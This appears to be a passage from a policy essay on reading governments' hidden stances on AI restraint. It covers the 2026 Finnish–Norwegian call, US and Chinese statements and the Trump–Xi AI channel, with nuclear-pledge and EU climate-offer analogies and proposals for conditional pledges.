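Memoirs can reveal a hidden view, but usually too late. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. Throughout that time, NATO's public strategy relied on the threat of first use. If McNamara was right, Moscow misjudged two presidents' private views. But by 1983 neither president was alive to confirm his account, and McNamara was campaigning against first use.

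Leaks are more timely, but people who leak documents usually choose them for a purpose. In October 2016 the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against UN talks on banning nuclear weapons rather than abstain, and a campaign group published it. The paper suggests that Washington thought some allies might waver, but it doesn't show how many wanted a ban.

Votes at the UN are public, so governments cast them under this kind of pressure. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to abstain that October. Its parliament had pressed the government to take part in the talks. The government did, but the following July it cast the only vote against the finished treaty. The abstention was therefore not a sign of hidden support in the government, though it may have been a sign of some in parliament.

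Closed briefings are even weaker evidence. An official who says privately that the government would accept a limit may hope the other side will hear of it. The claim would be more convincing if the government had also funded research on inspecting data centres, or if several officials with different interests gave the same account.

### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal on AI at the UN's headquarters in New York on September 21, 2026. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

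1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

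Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency began work in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

The launch list has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because one signatory is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* gives the number of countries as 21. Only eight of the EU's 27 members were on the list, and von der Leyen's signature doesn't show that the other 19 agreed. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, whose colleagues in charge of industry or defence may have other views.

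The Independent Singapore reports that nine more countries joined soon afterwards, which would bring the total to 29. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that leaders from 31 countries attended a follow-up meeting online on October 28, but a government can attend without endorsing the text.

The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the launch. For Britain and France, absence is poor evidence of opposition. France launched its own Paris Call seven weeks later, and Stubb supported it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the French meeting and planned to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France may have wanted to lead its own effort, and Britain may have preferred not to sign a text that Washington was likely to reject.

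Some of the support for the call existed before anyone asked for it. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on Wall Street Journal interviews, says Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to Støre within ten minutes that Canada would join. Støre told the Norwegian press that he had acted because people at AI companies had voiced concern about their own systems. The companies' statements in September therefore probably made it easier for governments to speak. This fits the information account, although the companies had also given governments new reasons to worry.

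Carney quickly accepted a call that committed Canada to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and sets no capability thresholds. The call also includes no request that anyone slow down. Støre came closest to making one in the launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The signatures therefore show support for testing and oversight, but only a hint of support for restraint.

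### What a conditional version would have added

The call's signatories say what companies, governments and UN members should do, but none promises to act if others do the same. In a conditional version, each government could have named an act within its own power, the number of partners it needed, and a date. A government could have written, for example, "From July 2027 we will let companies sell a new frontier model here only after an independent body has tested it, if at least nine other signatories do the same."

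A government that signed this pledge would risk delayed access to new models, so its signature would show how much it cared about testing. The numbers would also show which groups of countries could act together. The organisers could have added a question about restraint itself, such as whether each government would refuse to host training runs above an agreed size. As it stands, the signatures don't distinguish a government that would pass a law next year from one that just liked the wording.

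The follow-up meeting may produce better evidence. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme in which interested countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do. Reporting a domestic failure is embarrassing, so a list of countries that had filed reports would be more informative than the list of signatories.

### "We can't pause on AI"

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, manages the relationship with China on AI and is the American official who speaks most often about this. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He said something similar well before the September debate about slowing down. In June, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) covered a speech in which he said the United States had to stay ahead.

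Taken literally, Bessent's two sentences express doubt about China. A government with assurance payoffs would say the same if it thought China unlikely to restrain itself, and might change its mind if it learned otherwise. But a government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could also say it, because blaming China is easier than admitting that it would race regardless. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports his warning that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. That warning describes the harm of restraining alone, and doesn't show what he would want if China had stopped.

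Other remarks point more towards payoffs. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a congressional committee the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, and that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology. Someone who thinks this way sees a benefit in being ahead as well as a danger in being behind. He may also have been speaking to a domestic audience, since The Straits Times suggests that his September warning was aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. A claim about China is useful in that argument whether or not it is true.

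Trump's position is clearer. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he agreed in September to a system for alerting China to AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His reason concerns payoffs and would still apply if China offered to slow down. Reporter.gr reports that he told the UN the same week that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the speed of progress was no reason to halt it or constrain it with new global structures.

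The best explanation of these statements is real opposition. If Trump privately wanted a joint limit and was only afraid to move first, he could have said nothing at the UN, or said that America would consider a limit if China accepted inspections. He may have been holding out for better terms, but a negotiator who wants a deal usually gives the other side some idea of what terms would be enough.

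Trump's opposition may be narrower than it sounds, because he objects most strongly to global rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated the objection in Shenzhen on November 19, the day he met Xi Jinping. But he has been willing to make small agreements with Xi directly. An American official who favoured restraint would probably get further with a two-country proposal than with one made through the UN.

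### What Beijing has said

China's public statements are friendlier to cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China had already signed international statements on AI, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the United States also signed, and a statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

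These statements are weak evidence that China would restrain itself. Hardly any government would say it wanted AI to escape human control. China also has less access to advanced chips than the United States, which leads in AI, so it would gain if talk of safety slowed the United States down. Aumann's objection therefore applies to China's appeals.

Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Beijing think tank, was blunter at a conference in Malaysia, where he said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit, and that this is why it is so committed to AI leadership. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but if his explanation is right, China is racing partly to prevent American dominance, which an inspected limit on both countries could also prevent. Bessent likewise fears a Chinese lead. Each side's distrust of the other could be sustaining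 the race, but each might also welcome dominance for itself.

It is harder to explain why China did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call after signing other broad statements. It may not have wanted independent evaluators to have access to its models. It may also have preferred the world AI cooperation organisation that it proposed in 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. The organisers could ask Beijing which of the three demands it objects to.

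### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange practices for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan does not commit either government to slowing development.

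A government that wanted to race at full speed could still want such a channel, because it reduces the chance that an accident will look like an attack. Agreeing to it is therefore not a sign of hidden support for restraint, but using it could reveal more. If China reported a dangerous failure that American intelligence could not detect, Washington would learn that Beijing was willing to accept some embarrassment to make the arrangement work. Each side would also learn from the other's reports how seriously its rival took the danger, which matters because the fear of disaster helps determine which game they are playing.

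On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule is better evidence of what the US government wants than the friendly remarks at the summit, because it provoked a threat of retaliation. It shows that the government wants to keep the US lead, though some people favour a larger lead because it would leave time to slow down later.

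Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement appears to widen one that Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would limit how the two militaries use AI, but not how fast companies develop it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the two leaders went further, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

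The public heard two versions of the agreement. Bessent described a rule about military decisions to an American television channel, while Xinhua reported a broader remark by Xi about human control. The two accounts are compatible, but their differences would let either side say later that it agreed to something else. A joint text, published simultaneously in both capitals, would have made the terms common knowledge. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could publish such a text.

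### A pledge without the nuclear-armed states

The Humanitarian Pledge on nuclear weapons shows how much a list of supporting states can achieve without the most important ones. Austria issued the pledge alone in December 2014, at the end of a conference in Vienna that 158 states attended. Austria promised to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons and to help fill what it called a legal gap, since no treaty banned them worldwide. Other states could then add their names. Like the Finnish–Norwegian call, the pledge had no condition.

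| Date | Event | States |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2014** | Austria makes the pledge | 1 |
| **May 2015** | Endorsements by the end of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 107 |
| **December 2015** | The UN General Assembly votes on a resolution based on the pledge | 139 for, 29 against, 17 abstaining |
| **December 2016** | The Assembly votes to start negotiating a ban | 113 for, 35 against, 13 abstaining |
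| **July 2017** | Negotiators vote on the treaty | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining |

In all, 127 states formally endorsed the pledge. None of the nine nuclear-armed states, which had about 15,000 warheads in 2017, endorsed it or took part in the treaty negotiations.

The count was most useful to the states that signed. Many had openly called for nuclear disarmament for decades, but they were less sure how many others would go ahead with a ban that the nuclear powers opposed. Once more than 100 had endorsed the pledge, each could see that the General Assembly majority they needed to start negotiations was within reach. The public list therefore worked like a threshold, although the pledge's text didn't set one.

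The nuclear-armed states learned that they were more isolated than they might have hoped, but nothing new about each other. An American president who would have given up nuclear weapons if Russia and China did knew no more about Russia and China after 127 signatures than before. The pledge could not have revealed hidden support among the nine, because it had no provision for each to state what it would do if the other eight disarmed.

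Support also fell as the commitments became more demanding. At the conference in spring 2015, 159 states backed a separate statement that it was in humanity's interest never to use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances", but only 107 endorsed the pledge. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, backed the statement but not the pledge, and in October 2016 it voted against negotiating a ban. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided two years later not to sign it. Swedish newspapers had reported a warning from the American defence secretary that signing could damage military cooperation. By 2025 just over 70 states had joined the treaty, fewer than half the number that had backed the 2015 statement.

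Supporters of the ban argue that it works slowly, by making the weapons less respectable, and there is some evidence for this. Six months after the treaty vote, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its shares in companies involved in making nuclear weapons. This suggests that the number of states supporting a ban can slightly change incentives through investors, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

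### The EU's unused offer

The European Union made something much closer to a conditional pledge. In March 2007 its leaders promised to cut emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They would raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

Several other governments made offers of the same kind around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009.

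| Government | Cut by 2020 in any case | Cut if others did enough |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | 20% below 1990 | 30% |
| **Norway** | 30% below 1990 | 40% |
| **Australia** | 5% below 2000 | 15% or 25% |
| **Japan** | None | 25% below 1990 |

None of these governments ever judged that others had done enough. By most estimates, the cuts that developed countries offered after Copenhagen totaled less than 20%, well short of what the EU had wanted. Japan withdrew its offer in 2013, mainly because it had shut down its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident, a reason unrelated to other countries' promises.

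An organiser could not have used these offers to find a group of governments that met one another's conditions, as the holder did with the ten states in the earlier example. Each government had worded its condition differently, and none had said what figure would count as comparable. The EU also decided for itself whether its condition had been met, so it could decline to act without breaking its word, and other countries could not work out what they would have to do to get the extra ten points.

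Even a precise offer might have been too small to change anyone's mind. The EU emitted about 5.6 billion tonnes in 1990, so the extra cut was worth about 560 million tonnes a year, or roughly 1% of world emissions at the time. To reach 30% below its own 1990 level, the United States would have had to cut about three times that amount on top of what it had offered. It had little reason to do that just to secure the European cut.

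The EU's conditional offer of a 30% cut did reveal disagreement within Europe. In July 2010 the environment ministers of Britain, France and Germany called for a move to 30% without waiting for others. Economic ministers in Paris and Berlin had opposed this, as did Poland. That spring the European Commission had estimated that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion a year by 2020. This was only €11 billion more than its original estimate for the 20% cut, which it had since lowered to €48 billion because of the recession. The EU stayed at 20%. Its true position seems to have been a stalemate between governments, with the condition as a convenient compromise.

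The EU offered to cut its emissions to 30% below 1990 levels by 2020, instead of 20%, if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts. Its emissions in 2020 were about 31% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic, so the condition was a poor guide to what Europe could manage. Governments asked about AI may similarly misjudge how difficult restraint would be. A useful conditional offer on AI would have to define comparable effort in advance, for example as a ceiling on the computing power of a single training run, and name a third party to decide whether others had met it.

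### What a count could add without Washington and Beijing

Reporter.gr observes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards on AI mostly buy their AI from elsewhere. They can't pause training runs in other countries or reveal what Washington or Beijing privately wants, but they can still make useful promises to each other.

Countries that are customers of AI developers have some power if they act together. Suppose independent testing would cost a developer $200 million a year, no matter how many countries required it, and the developer earns $30 million a year in each of 20 countries. It would do better to leave a single country that demanded the test, but leaving seven would cost it $210 million, so it would agree to the test. Each government would then be wise to sign a pledge that takes effect once six others have joined, and a published count would show how close they were.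 The EU already requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them, which would help. The main risk is American retaliation, since Trump has threatened tariffs over other countries' rules for technology companies. Such a pledge would lead to testing and perhaps short delays, but not a pause.

Two of the 20 launch countries, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, could matter more to a pledge that limits computing power than the other 18 together. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building some of the world's largest data centres.

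The most valuable promise that such countries could make would be conditional on the two absent powers: "If the United States and China agree on a limit, we will not host any training run above it." Without this promise, officials in either capital could object that a limit would only drive developers to the Gulf or Southeast Asia. That objection would be much weaker if 30 governments had signed, including those with cheap energy and large data centres. The promise would require little of the signatories at first, so it would be weak evidence of how much they wanted restraint. It would be valuable because it would make a joint limit more attractive to both powers, by leaving developers fewer places to escape it.

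A trusted signatory could also help find out what the United States and China want. Singapore, for example, has good relations with both and has hosted sensitive meetings, including the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un. It could run an information escrow in which each government named the largest training run it would allow if the other accepted the same limit. Singapore would reveal the answers only if both were below an agreed ceiling. Both governments would have to trust Singapore to keep its computers secure. If the escrow failed, each could still say publicly that the other would never agree.
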